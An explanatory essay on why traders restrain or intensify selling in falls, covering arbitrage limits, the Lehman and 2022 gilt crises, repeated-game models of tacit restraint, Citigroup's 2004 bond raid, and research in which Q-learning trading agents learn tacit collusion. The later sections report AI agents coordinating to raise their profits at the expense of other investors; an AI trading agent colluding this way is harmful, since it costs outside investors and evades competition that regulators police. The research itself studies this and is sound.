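Suppose a share trades at $97, each trader's sale lowers the price by $1, and most traders have limits near $95 that force them to sell. If two traders sell, they may push a third to its limit, and its forced sale may push a fourth. A trader who sees this coming would rather sell at $97 than at $92. At $110, the same two sales would not bring anyone near a limit, so traders would have no reason to hurry. Near the limits, the incentives resemble those in a bank run, with each trader selling because the others are selling.

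This model has only one outcome at each point, whereas in the fund example both staying and leaving are equilibria. Morris and Shin use global games, a technique in which small differences in private information rule out all but one equilibrium, and find a single trigger point at which the run begins. They expect the price to form a sharp V around that point.

This is a good argument that short horizons can amplify a fall, but the loss limits matter as much as the horizons. A trader that valued profits ten years away but had to close its position at $95 would face much the same choice at $97. AI agents could face this problem too, because firms pass their orders through controls outside the AI, as the FMSB review described. If those controls include a loss limit, the agent may have to sell in a fall even if its objective favours holding.

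### Patient traders who run out of money

Even without a fixed loss limit, traders can lack the money to wait for a price to correct. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models arbitrageurs, specialists who invest other people's money in assets they know are mispriced. In the model, an asset's price is certain to reach its true value on the last of three dates. The arbitrageurs know this and maximise their expected profit on that date, so they give no weight to how they look in the meantime. Some still sell when the price is lowest.

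Here is the numerical example, scaled so that the true value is 100.

1. On the first date, pessimistic traders would pay only 70 for the whole supply of the asset. The arbitrageurs invest all the 20 they manage, which brings the price to 90.
2. On the second date, the pessimists would pay only 60. The falling price has reduced the value of the arbitrageurs' holdings, and clients who see the loss withdraw some of what remains. The arbitrageurs have 16.4 left, and the price is 76.4.
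3. On the third date, the price is 100.

On the second date the asset offers a guaranteed gain of 31%, yet the arbitrageurs cut their holdings from 22.2% of the supply to 21.4%. If they could have raised their funds back to 20, the price would have been 80. Most of the gap between 80 and the actual price comes from losses that nobody replaced, since the price would have been only 77.1 even without client withdrawals.

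The arbitrageurs can prepare by keeping some cash on the first date, but this is worthwhile only if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%. Below that, they invest everything and have to sell if pessimism deepens. At a 50% chance, they keep 2.6 of their 20 in cash. The price is then lower on the first date (87.4) and higher on the second (77.7) than if they had invested everything, and they buy more of the asset as it falls. Brunnermeier and Pedersen reached a similar conclusion about spare capital.

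Clients have good reason to leave, because they see the returns but don't understand the strategy, so they can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgement. A contract that locked their money in would solve the arbitrageurs' problem, but the clients might be stuck with a bad manager for years. Shleifer and Vishny think this is why such contracts are uncommon. They expect established funds to do better than new ones in the long run, because clients trust established funds for longer and those funds have more money when prices are furthest from true value.

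The paper also describes three pressures that its model leaves out. Lenders may demand repayment when the value of the collateral falls close to the amount owed. A boss who is unsure of a subordinate's ability may close the subordinate's losing position before it can recover. And arbitrageurs who dislike risk may sell voluntarily to stay in business, because they fear that another loss would drive their clients away.

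All three could apply to an AI trading agent. Its operator is even less able than a fund's client to tell whether a run of losses comes from bad luck or a faulty strategy, and can switch the agent off at any time. An agent that learns from recent results may also abandon a sound strategy on its own. Shleifer and Vishny note that traders who think the world keeps changing rely on less past data, so a few poor returns change their beliefs more. A Q-learner with a high learning rate has the same weakness, even if its discount factor is close to 1.

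### Who sold after Lehman's failure

The best evidence that long-horizon investors behave differently comes from the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008. Cella and colleagues used the quarterly reports that US investment managers must file if they control at least $100 million of certain securities. They calculated each investor's turnover by dividing the value of its purchases and sales in a quarter by the average value of its portfolio. They averaged each investor's turnover from the start of 2002 to the middle of 2007, so that the crisis couldn't affect the results, and classed investors with high turnover as short-horizon.

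Around the bankruptcy, short-horizon investors sold almost 21% of their holdings, while long-horizon investors sold 7%. The researchers then sorted 3,415 companies by the average turnover of their institutional owners, and compared the third with the highest turnover to the third with the lowest. They measured each share's abnormal return from June 2008, which is the part of its return that market-wide movements do not explain.

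| Average abnormal return since June 2008 | Shares held mostly by short-horizon investors | Shares held mostly by long-horizon investors |
|---|---|---|
| Five weeks after the bankruptcy | about −12% | about −4% |
| Eight weeks after | about −22% | −0.28% |

By the 25th week, the shares held by short-horizon investors had recovered, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. The recovery suggests that these investors' selling was not based on knowledge of problems at the companies. Cella and colleagues found the same pattern of larger falls and larger recoveries in October 1987, August 1998, August 2007 and March 2008. The pattern remained after they accounted for differences in the shares' riskiness and liquidity, and for withdrawals from the mutual funds and hedge funds that owned them. In ordinary times, short-horizon investors sold no more than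 other investors, and possibly less.

This substantially supports the view that longer horizons make falls smaller. But the study measures the holding period, which is only one of the five things called long-term. An investor can have low turnover because it values distant profits, because its rules require it to hold, or because its clients rarely leave. Investors whose funding had depended more on recent performance had higher turnover, and one of the study's tests used this link to isolate trading meant to keep clients from leaving. The shares owned by such investors again fell further and recovered more.

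They conclude that horizons matter beyond actual withdrawals, which seems right. A short horizon is harder to separate from the fear of future withdrawals, because that fear is one cause of short horizons. If an investor has a short horizon for this reason, changing its objective without changing its funding might achieve little.

These investors also hold shares for much longer than trading software does. From 1986 to 2009, institutional owners kept their shares for a little under 14 months on average at the companies with the shortest-term owners, and for about 40 months at the companies with the longest-term owners. The study shows what happens when investors' holding periods differ by a couple of years, which is little evidence about software that holds shares for seconds or hours.

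### Long-term investors in the gilt crisis

Pension funds were among the long-horizon investors in the study by Cella and colleagues. But in September 2022, UK pension schemes were at the centre of a forced sale of government bonds, known as gilts, even though many of the pensions they had promised were not due for decades.

When interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to cover those pensions. To protect itself, it can put money into a liability-driven investment (LDI) fund, which borrows to buy gilts. Gilts gain value when rates fall. When rates rise, the pensions become cheaper to cover, but the gilts lose value and the fund's lenders demand more collateral. In *LASH risk and Interest Rates*, Alfaro, Bahaj and colleagues (2024) study the general problem, that an institution protecting itself against insolvency in this way may need cash just when its solvency improves.

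On 23 September the UK government announced a "mini-budget" with a large fiscal expansion, and gilt yields rose by more than a percentage point in four days. A rise of that size lowers the price of a 20-year gilt by about 20%. Jon Cunliffe, then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in a letter of 5 October that on the worst day the 30-year gilt yield rose by 0.67 percentage points between morning and evening. Managers warned the Bank that several LDI funds were likely to owe more than they owned (Cunliffe, 2022). The funds would have started to wind up the next morning, and their lenders would probably have sold the gilts they held as collateral, pushing prices down further. The Bank intervened on 28 September, and 30-year yields fell by more than a percentage point that day, according to Professional Pensions' *Bank of England says lessons must be learned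 from LDI crisis*.

In *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker estimate that LDI funds sold about £25 billion of gilts in five weeks, nearly a third of that in the first five days. To separate the effect of these sales from the mini-budget's, they compared gilts of similar maturity that LDI funds held in different amounts. They estimate that the sales lowered prices by about 7% at the peak, roughly half of the total fall. Their working paper, *Fire Sales of Safe Assets* (2024), gives a figure nearer 10%, but also attributes about half of the fall to LDI selling.

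The schemes had enough assets but could not move their money fast enough. LDI debt was never more than 15–20% of the combined balance sheet of the funds and the schemes behind them. Pinter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scheme that has £100 and wants to own £150 of gilts. If it borrows the other £50 itself and gilt prices fall by 20%, it still has £120 of gilts against £50 of debt, and can wait. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund, the fund borrows £120 and buys the £150 of gilts. After the same fall, the fund has £120 of gilts and £120 of debt, so the £30 is gone. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere, but its trustees may have to approve the transfer, and the fund may need to sell gilts before they do.

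Both arrangements serve the same scheme, with the same pensions to pay and the same reasons to think about the distant future, but only one leads to a forced sale. UK rules might not let a scheme borrow as freely as the first arrangement assumes, as a reader commented under the article, but other evidence also supports the comparison. UK life insurers, which are economically similar to pension schemes, did not suffer the same stress. LDI funds that pooled money from several schemes, and so needed several schemes to act, sold about 11 percentage points more of their gilts than funds serving a single scheme.

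*An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) looked at a broader group that included pension schemes and insurers, and put its net sales at over £36 billion between 23 September and 14 October. Firms that had borrowed more against their gilts beforehand sold more during the crisis. Three firms accounted for more than 70% of the group's sales to the main gilt dealers. With so few sellers, each must have seen its own sales lower the price of the gilts it had left. That loss should make a long-term trader hold back, but these firms could not because they needed the cash.

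Some hedge funds did have money to spare, but they bought few gilts during the crisis. Pinter thinks they were timing their purchases to earn the highest return. The later working paper found that hedge funds waited to enter the market until prices had reached the bottom. These funds were potential buyers because they could wait, but that also let them hold out for a better price while others were selling. In a rising market, a patient trader may likewise hold an overpriced share because it expects to sell it for more later.

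A scheme that foresaw the danger could have avoided some of the forced selling by keeping more cash in its LDI fund or arranging faster transfers. But holding spare cash has a cost in ordinary times, as it did for Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs.

So the second premise holds only for a trader that can wait. Its objective must cover the time between the trade and the loss, measured in clock time rather than in number of decisions, and it must be able to connect the loss to the trade. It also needs funding that lasts until the price recovers, which no change to its objective can provide.

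## When repeated dealing makes restraint an equilibrium

A trader that is able to wait may still choose to attack, as the predator does in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, where the game is played once and nobody can retaliate. Large traders in real markets often meet again. If today's victim could be the one with spare cash next month, a patient trader has to weigh the profit from preying now against the losses from being preyed on later. This is the best argument for the third premise, that restraint is an equilibrium if all the agents count their future losses.

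### The trigger condition

Suppose two large traders, A and B, each have something to sell every week, and each can either leave the other's sale alone or prey on it. The table gives their weekly profits, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B preys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A preys** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so in a single week both prey. But suppose the game is repeated and both traders answer the first attack by preying for good, as in the example of the thinly traded share. This is called a trigger strategy. Let c be the profit when both hold back (3), d the profit from preying on a trader who holds back (5), and p the profit when both prey (1). A trader who always holds back earns c every week, which is worth c/(1 − ρ) in total. A trader who preys now earns d once and p in every later week. Holding back is at least as good if

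c/(1 − ρ) ≥ d + ρ · p/(1 − ρ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − ρ and rearranging gives

ρ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a ρ of 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and preying is worth 14. At a ρ of 0.3, holding back is worth 4.3 and preying is worth 5.4, so the traders prey on each other from the first week. The threat of punishment is credible because preying every week is itself an equilibrium.

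So the third premise is true of this game. If both agents give next week's profit at least half the weight of this week's, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even if neither agent cares about the market or the other agent.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

Restraint is one equilibrium among many. By the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play in a repeated game can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets a higher average payoff than the others could hold that player down to. In this game a trader can always get at least 1 a week by preying, so sufficiently patient traders could sustain any pattern that gives both of them more than 1 a week on average.

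With ρ at 0.9, for example, there is an equilibrium in which A preys on B every second week and B never preys. A averages 4 a week and B 1.5. B accepts this because if it retaliated, both would prey for good and B would get 1 a week. The theorem doesn't determine whether the traders will reach mutual restraint, this lopsided arrangement or constant predation, and making them more patient tends to add equilibria without removing any.

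The same inequality also applies when cooperation between traders harms everyone else. Let c be what each of two traders earns by jointly pushing up a price and selling to latecomers, and d what one earns by selling before the other does. If ρ is high enough, they can sustain the manipulation, just as the two traders above can sustain restraint.

### Racing and fading

Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan (2007), in *Episodic Liquidity Crises*, model trading as a repeated game to explain why liquidity is usually good but occasionally vanishes. A study they cite found only 14 months of poor liquidity across the US stock market between 1962 and 1999. In their model, large traders usually refrain from preying on one another, and liquidity vanishes when they stop refraining.

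The price is

P = U + γX + λY

Here U is the expected value of the asset's future dividends, X is the number of shares the large traders hold together, and Y is the rate at which they buy, which is negative when they sell. The coefficient γ sets the permanent price impact, since a sale lowers X for good, and λ sets the temporary impact. (Brunnermeier and Pedersen used λ for something closer to γ.) Carlin and colleagues cite measurements of both effects on the New York Stock Exchange, where blocks of more than 10,000 shares had a permanent impact of about 0.07% and a temporary one of about 0.05%.

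One trader must sell a block of shares by the end of the day. If nobody else knows, it sells at an even pace to keep its temporary impact on the price as small as possible. If another large trader knows, that trader can prey on the seller, although in the basic model the predator must end the day with the holdings it started with.

Their formulas describe how a seller and a predator would trade during a one-day sale of 100,000 shares, in a market where the block's permanent price impact is ten times the temporary impact of selling it evenly. In the first two-thirds of the day, the seller sells about 48,000 shares while the predator sells short about 44,000, which traders call racing. In the last third, the seller sells its remaining 52,000 while the predator buys back its 44,000, which is called fading. The predator has therefore sold before most of the price fall and bought after it.

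For every $100 the seller loses to predation in this example, the predator gains about $67. The other $33 goes to the long-term investors, who buy the same number of shares they would have anyway but pay less for them. Across all markets in the model, the predator gains between $50 and $80 for every $100 the seller loses.

Restraint is worthwhile because of that missing money. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, the predator gained exactly the 32 that its victim lost. If two such traders took turns as predator and victim, they would break even over the years, and holding back would gain them nothing. In the trigger condition, c would equal p and the threshold would be 1. When part of the victim's loss goes to other people, two traders who prey on each other both end up poorer, so c is greater than p.

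When several traders must sell a fixed total at the same time, they race each other and all sell too early, even without a predator. The resulting loss grows with the number of traders. When temporary impact is very small, a group of three loses 50% more than a group of two, and a very large group loses three times as much as a group of two. This result is for a one-off game, so it shows that larger groups have more to gain from restraint, but it doesn't show that they can sustain it.

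### Who can sustain restraint in the model

In the repeated version, two large traders each have some chance, in every period, of having to sell a block quickly. If only one has to sell, restraint means the other does not interfere. If both have to sell, restraint means both sell at an even pace. The first attack by either trader ends cooperation for good.

How patient they need to be depends on how often they need each other's help. The next table applies Carlin and colleagues' condition to the market in the example above.

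| How often each trader has to sell in a hurry | Lowest ρ at which both hold back |
|---|---|
| One period in 2 | 0.73 |
| One period in 10 | 0.95 |
| One period in 100 | 0.995 |

A trader who holds back gives up a sure profit today in return for a favour it may not need for a long time. If a period is a trading day, restraint in the last row requires an effective horizon of about 200 trading days. If forced sales happened only once every few years, restraint would require a ρ even closer to 1.

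The two traders must also need help at similar rates. A firm that almost never has to sell in a hurry gains little from restraint and would do better to prey whenever it can. When forced sales are rare, even traders with a ρ of 1 cannot sustain restraint unless the safer one needs help at least half as often as the other, and in some markets at least four-fifths as often. Carlin and colleagues think a trader's need for help may depend on how many clients it trades for. In one of their examples, restraint becomes impossible when one trader has more than about 64% of the business, so a dominant trader might want its rival to grow.

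Restraint is easier to sustain when permanent price impact is high relative to temporary impact, because traders who exploit a forced seller capture less of what the seller loses. With forced sales one period in ten, the required ρ falls from about 0.97 to 0.90 as this ratio goes from one extreme to the other. Traders in markets with a high ratio also race each other hardest once restraint fails. Carlin and colleagues therefore expect a widely traded growth stock to have steady liquidity that occasionally disappears, and a thinly traded corporate bond to have liquidity that varies more often but less dramatically. They knew of no study that had sorted securities in a way that would test this.

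All these figures assume that each trader fixes its selling schedule in the morning. When Carlin and colleagues let the traders react to each other during the day, the traders race harder to sell, and more of the victim's loss goes to others in the market. If temporary price impact is negligible, the predator keeps a third of the victim's loss instead of half, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

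Restraint in this model benefits the two traders but not clearly anyone else. The long-term investors lose the discount they would have got from a race. An outsider who needs to sell is worse placed, because the two traders can offer to handle the sale for a fee, and the outsider will pay up to the full amount that predation would have cost. Carlin and colleagues call the traders a cartel and suggest that their arrangement could keep the gap between buying and selling prices wide. This arrangement is tacit collusion by the definition used here. Calm prices in such a market would be both the benefit that optimists hope for and a reason for a regulator to investigate.

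### Large events

So far the amount at stake has been the same every time. Suppose instead that the payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1 are for an average week, and that in a week with s times as much at stake, every payoff is s times as large. Preying in such a week brings an extra 2s immediately. It costs 2 in each average week afterwards, which is worth 2ρ/(1 − ρ) today. Restraint therefore holds only if

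s ≤ ρ/(1 − ρ)

The traders hold back if the stakes are no more than 9 times the average for ρ = 0.9, or 99 times the average for ρ = 0.99.

This calculation overstates the limit because it assumes that the traders would hold back in every later week. If some later events will be too large for restraint to hold, the traders have less future cooperation to lose. Suppose half of the average comes from rare, enormous events in which everyone preys anyway. Then the limit at a ρ of 0.9 is at most 4.5 times the average. Traders would also prey in any events between 4.5 and 9 times the average, which would lower the limit further.

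In Carlin and colleagues' model, the stakes also rise faster than the size of the sale. The predator's profit grows with the square of that size, because a sale twice as large moves the price twice as far on twice as many shares. A sale only 3 times the usual size therefore reaches a limit of 9 times the usual stakes, and a sale about 10 times the usual size reaches a limit of 99 times.

Carlin and colleagues then let the size of forced sales vary at random. The traders tacitly settle on a cut-off and prey on a seller only when its forced sale exceeds it. Afterwards they return to holding back, without punishing anyone. In the authors' account, each trader is protected only as long as it manages its own risks responsibly.

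A cut-off can work only if the ratio C/K, which compares the future benefit of restraint with the profit from one attack, is high enough. When all sales are the same size, the ratio has to be at least 1. When sizes follow a normal distribution, it has to be at least 4.67, because restraint can't cover the biggest sales, which account for much of the potential benefit. In the example where each trader has to sell one period in ten, the higher threshold raises the lowest workable ρ from 0.95 to almost 0.99. At that ρ, the cut-off is 1.37 standard deviations and about one forced sale in six sets off predation. If ρ rises to 0.995, the traders can sustain a cut-off of up to about 3.3 standard deviations, at which only about one forced sale in 900 sets off predation.

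Patience makes breakdowns rare here, but the remaining ones come from the largest sales, which are also the sales that worry regulators most. Very large shocks are more common in real markets than a normal distribution implies, so one in 900 is probably optimistic.

If the two traders meet in several markets, an attack in one can bring punishment in all of them. This makes restraint easier, and the lowest C/K at which restraint works falls from 4.67 with one market to 3.35 with two and 1.98 with ten. But the traders now consider the total at stake across all the markets, and when it is too high they prey in every market at once, so crises become rarer but affect more markets. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, trouble spreads because falling prices push more traders into distress, whereas here it can spread between solvent traders because they have stopped cooperating.

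### Citigroup's bond sale of August 2004

Carlin and colleagues use Citigroup's sale of European government bonds on 2 August 2004 as their real-world example. They quote a *New York Times* report in which rival dealers complained that the bank had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market and drive down prices. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, investigated and described what happened in its *Final Notice* (2005).

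Much of the trading took place on MTS, an electronic platform whose dealers had to quote prices for certain bonds for a minimum time each day. Citigroup's traders noticed that the total amount quoted had grown very large, and they adapted their software to accept almost all the offers to buy simultaneously. They called the plan "Dr Evil". On the morning of the trade, they spent over an hour buying bond futures, while the prices of futures and bonds rose. Then, at about 10:28, they sent 188 sell orders to MTS in 18 seconds. They sold €11.3 billion of bonds there, close to a normal day's trading for the whole platform, and another €1.5 billion elsewhere.

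The traders had meant to sell only €8–9 billion of bonds, but had expected 20–30% of the orders to fail. They found that they had sold bonds they didn't own, so they bought back €3.8 billion about an hour later. The day's profit was just under £10 million.

Between 10:25 and 10:35, the quotes available in the 119 bonds they had targeted shrank from about €12.4 billion to €195 million. Prices in a sample of these bonds fell by between 0.15% and 0.37%, and most recovered about half of the fall within an hour. Some dealers withdrew their quotes for up to three days. MTS imposed an emergency limit on trade size until 10 September.

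Dealers may not have been restraining themselves before this trade, although it looks like a breakdown of restraint. The Independent also reported that rivals had relied on a "gentleman's agreement". According to GlobalCapital's *Under pressure, Citigroup climbs down on govie raid*, however, the bank had broken a taboo that nobody could have put into words beforehand, and several leading bankers did not think it had done anything culpable. One said the trade was unfair only because he hadn't thought of it himself. The taboo could still have been real, since restraint can be tacit. But the large quotes were recent and the software was new, so other dealers may have left the opportunity alone because they hadn't seen it. In that case, their inaction would not show whether they feared retaliation.

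The punishment doesn't match the model well either. In the model, rivals punish an attack by preying in return, but Citigroup's most expensive punishment seems to have come from its customers, the governments whose bonds it had sold. *Citigroup still affected by 'Dr Evil' bond strategy* reports Bloomberg figures showing that the bank arranged 10.1% of European governments' debt sales in 2003 and only 2.3% in the nearly two years after the trade. The FSA took away the profit and fined the bank a further £4 million. MTS suspended it for a month, as Finextra's *MTS wise men punish Citi with one month trading ban* reported.

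The customers could do this because they knew who had made the trade and Citigroup wanted to keep its other business with them. A trading agent with no customers and anonymous orders would have kept the profit and lost nothing. Euromoney's *Strong medicine from Dr Evil* suggested, only half in jest, that a trader with an idea like this should take it to a hedge fund.

Two weeks before the trade, a Citigroup trader set out the strategy in an email. According to GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine*, he argued that the trade would destabilise MTS, drive out some of the smaller dealers and lead to a system that was more profitable for big banks. The FSA found that some of the traders involved had not seen the email, that not all of them agreed with it, and that the bank had been careless but had not set out to disrupt the platform. The email therefore doesn't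 prove what Citigroup intended, but it does show that a trader thinking about profits years ahead could see damage to the market as a benefit.

### Hidden trades, crowds and newcomers

The two traders in Carlin and colleagues' model always know who has to sell and who has preyed. The researchers had in mind dealers in thinly traded bonds, who negotiate by phone and know one another's habits. In a 2005 draft, they predicted that liquidity would be mostly stable in non-anonymous markets. The evidence they cite for cooperation also comes from markets with lasting relationships. When a stock moved to a different part of the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor, for instance, brokers who moved with it and kept dealing with the same specialist had lower trading costs.

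On an anonymous exchange, a trader may take some time to notice that a rival is preying on it. If the victim in the weekly game notices only after ten weeks, the predator collects 5 each week for ten weeks before the punishment starts. The trigger condition becomes ρ¹⁰ ≥ 0.5, so ρ has to be at least 0.93. If the victim never notices, no discount factor is high enough to sustain restraint.

A trader who can see the price but not who moved it can use a price-trigger strategy, punishing other traders when the price moves as if someone had cheated. Agents in Dou and colleagues' simulations learned to do this. But bad news also makes prices fall. Carlin and colleagues point to older models of collusion in which nobody ever cheats, yet players still punish each other at times because an outside event moved the price and looked like cheating. This kind of restraint therefore leads to occasional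 bouts of aggressive selling, some of which will begin just after bad news, when the market is already falling.

Restraint is also harder to sustain among more traders. Suppose the traders share a total profit of 6 when all hold back and 2 when all prey, while a lone predator still gets 5. With two traders the threshold is 0.5, as before. With ten it is 0.92, and with a hundred it is 0.99, because each trader's share of the profit from restraint shrinks while the profit from preying alone stays the same. These payoffs are only an illustration, and a lone predator's profit might change with the number of traders. But a larger group also has more trouble working out who attacked, and if everyone preys as punishment, the traders who held back suffer too.

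Newcomers also make restraint harder to sustain, and a model with two permanent traders leaves them out. A trader who intends to stay for a week can prey on everyone who is holding back, collect 5 and leave. The established traders could refuse to hold back for anyone without a record, but they can't recognise newcomers in an anonymous market. Even a familiar name is weak evidence of how a software agent will behave, because its owner may have retrained or replaced it overnight.

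### The danger of ruin

A trader also gives less weight to the future if it may not survive. If it has a 50% chance of going out of business before next week, its ρ of 0.9 is in effect 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so it will prey if it can. Its rival can work this out and has no reason to hold back, so the trader loses its rival's restraint when it most needs it. Carlin and colleagues note that in extreme distress the game acquires a last period. Nobody has a reason to hold back in that period, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the one before, and cooperation unravels from the end.

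Restraint is harder to sustain when an attack can ruin the victim, because a ruined trader can't retaliate. Suppose that preying on a weakened rival earns 5 and drives it out of the market, after which the survivor earns 4 a week, compared with 3 a week under mutual restraint. With a discount factor ρ of 0.9, preying is worth 41 and holding back is worth 30. With ρ at 0.99, preying is worth 401 and holding back 300. As long as the survivor earns at least as much alone as it did under mutual restraint, preying is worth more at any discount factor below 1, and in this example its advantage grows with patience. In the email, the Citigroup trader made much the same argument about the smaller dealers.

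## How learning agents come to trade less aggressively together

The traders in Carlin and colleagues' model know who has to sell, who has attacked and what retaliation would cost. A Q-learning agent has none of this information and only receives a few numbers, places an order and records the profit. The fourth premise is that such agents will learn to trade less aggressively anyway, and researchers have tested this in simulations.

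These experiments follow the pattern of *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which Q-learning programs set the prices of competing products in a market without random shocks or private information. The programs learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival that cut its price. Dou and colleagues applied the method to financial markets. Their July 2025 working paper has not been through peer review, though according to Dou's website the *American Economic Review* has asked for a revised version.

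The agents in the game have private information about an asset's value, and restraint means trading less aggressively on that information. No agent has to sell quickly, and there is no predatory trading.

### The market and its two benchmarks

The model extends the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In each period, the participants trade a new asset that expires when the period ends, such as an option in its last hours. Its value averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Two speculators each learn the exact value before placing an order. A noise trader places a random order for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash. A third group, price-driven investors, looks only at the price, selling when it is above 1 and buying when it is below. The paper calls them "information-insensitive investors".

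A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and the noise trader's orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price. It wants to avoid holding stock itself, and it also wants a price close to the asset's value. In the baseline market, the first aim dominates because the price-driven investors are so willing to trade. They sell 500 units for every 1 that the price rises above average, so the market maker raises the price by about 0.002 for each unit ordered:

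price ≈ 1 + 0.002 × (A's order + B's order + noise trader's order)

If the asset is worth 2 and the noise trader's order is zero, the model's formulas give these results for speculators A and B.

| Orders | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 167 | 1.67 | 56 | 56 |
| Both buy 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| A buys 187.5, B buys 125 | 1.625 | 70 | 47 |

The first row is the competitive benchmark, the Nash equilibrium when the game is played once. The second row is the cartel benchmark, in which the speculators maximise their joint profit. The third row shows why a cartel can't last in a single period, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma. If the news were always this big and each speculator could see the other's orders, they could satisfy the trigger condition and sustain the cartel at any discount factor (ρ) above about 0.53.

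Dou and colleagues then replace the speculators with Q-learning agents, each choosing among 15 order sizes. An agent distinguishes 31 levels of last period's price and 10 levels each of the last and current asset values, so its table has 3,100 states and 46,500 entries. Agents explore by picking orders at random, and do so less often as they gain experience. An agent that has seen a particular asset value a million times still picks a random order 61% of the time when that value comes up, but less than 1% of the time after seeing it ten million times. The market maker also learns, by fitting its pricing rule to the last 10,000 periods.

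The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued every run until neither agent had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, depending on the settings.

### What the agents earned

Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the cartel profit. The agents averaged about 0.75 when the noise trader's orders had a standard deviation of only 0.1. A perfect cartel of two earns only an eighth more than two competitors, so the agents' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. If the agents scaled back their orders evenly, each would buy about 146 units in the example instead of 167, and the price would rise to 1.58 instead of 1.67.

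Profits fell as noise increased, then rose again when noise became very high. The next table shows who paid for these profits, measured by average profit per period. The market maker roughly broke even in every case.

| Market | Each agent | Price-driven investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many price-driven investors, noise of 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Many price-driven investors, noise of 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
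| Many price-driven investors, noise of 250 | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few price-driven investors, noise of 2 | 0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would have occurred without collusion. The agents know what the asset is worth and the others don't, so in the first market two competing speculators would still have earned about 49 each. Collusion accounts for only about 10 of the 108 that the price-driven investors lost.

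### Low noise: a price trigger that nobody designed

The agents can't see each other's orders, but when there is little noise they can infer the total from the price, and they learn to use this information.

1. At first, both agents trade mostly at random. Big orders do best against a random rival, so the table entries for big orders rise.
2. As exploration fades, both agents place big orders all the time. The price now moves strongly with the asset's value, profits drop, and the entries for big orders sink in every state.
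3. In states where last period's price moved only moderately, the entries for big orders eventually sink below those for small orders. Both agents begin to place small orders in these states.
4. Small orders move the price only moderately, so the next period starts in the same kind of state. Both agents earn more, and the entries for small orders rise.
5. In states where last period's price moved strongly, big orders still have the highest entries. An unusually large price move therefore sends both agents back to big orders for a while.

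Each agent trades one way after a moderate price move and another way after a large one. Together, these two behaviours work as a price-trigger strategy, even though neither agent has any concept of punishment.

Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one trained agent to place a bigger order for a single period. It made more money that period and its rival made less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also added unexpected noise orders of different sizes. The agents ignored an order equal to 0.25% of their average order but reacted about equally strongly to orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, as one would expect of a trigger. In the July 2024 version of the paper, they say that the agents usually stopped punishing after two periods.

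These reactions look very similar to those of rational traders using a price-trigger strategy, partly because the researchers chose the length and strength of the theoretical punishment to match the agents' behaviour. A more convincing test removed last period's price from what the agents could see. The agents then stopped punishing, and the extra profit fell to zero.

This requires enough price-driven investors as well as low noise. When there are few of them, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed speculators then have to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, and they can tell little from the price about whether either of them has deviated. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can't sustain a price trigger in such a market, and their learning agents didn't learn one.

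### High noise: agents that give up on big orders

When the noise trader's orders have a standard deviation of 100, a typical order moves the price by 0.2, which is more than the 0.17 gap between the competitive price and the cartel price in the example. The agents can no longer tell from the price whether a rival has deviated, so they learn to almost ignore it. They still trade less than competitive traders would, because of what the paper calls over-pruning.

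Suppose an agent places a big buy order and the noise trader happens to buy too. The price rises, the agent does badly, and the entry for big orders falls. If it falls below the entry for a smaller order, the agent stops placing big orders except when it explores. The entry is then rarely updated, so it stays too low.

Good luck leads to overestimates, which don't last as long as underestimates. If the noise trader happens to sell, the agent makes an unusually large profit and the entry for big orders becomes too high. The agent then keeps placing big orders, and the results gradually bring the entry back down.

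Agents are most likely to give up on big orders because noise changes the profit on them more. In the example, a typical noise order changes the profit on 125 units by 25 and the profit on 187.5 units by 37.5. An agent whose rival buys 125 would gain only about 8 on average by buying 187.5 instead of 125, which is small compared with these swings. After enough trading, both agents have given up on orders that would have paid them more, and because both have done so, both earn more than they would in competition. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

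In their forced-deviation test, the deviating agent again made more money at its rival's expense, but this time it went back to its usual orders the next period and the rival didn't react. In the March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues add that the agents' profits rose with the learning rate α. This fits the explanation, since an agent with a higher α gives more weight to its latest trades and is more easily misled by a run of bad luck.

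Nothing protects this kind of restraint from a firm with a better learning algorithm, which could discover that large orders are profitable and take profits from the others indefinitely. Dou and colleagues think firms are unlikely to do this, because their rivals would improve their algorithms too and everyone's profits would shrink. That might deter a patient firm that expects its rivals to notice, but then fear of retaliation among people at the firm, rather than the agents' own learning, would sustain the arrangement.

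### Whether restraint needs patience

Dou and colleagues repeated the experiments with values of ρ, which represents the agents' patience, from 0.05 to the baseline of 0.95. In the low-noise market, more patient agents colluded more. The price became less informative and further from the asset's value, and the paper's measure of liquidity fell. This agrees with their theory and with the folk theorem.

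In the high-noise market, changing ρ made almost no difference to how restrained the agents became. An agent with a ρ of 0.05, which gives almost no weight to anything beyond the current trade, became about as restrained as one with a ρ of 0.95. Over-pruning comes from errors in estimating profits, and patience does little to correct those errors.

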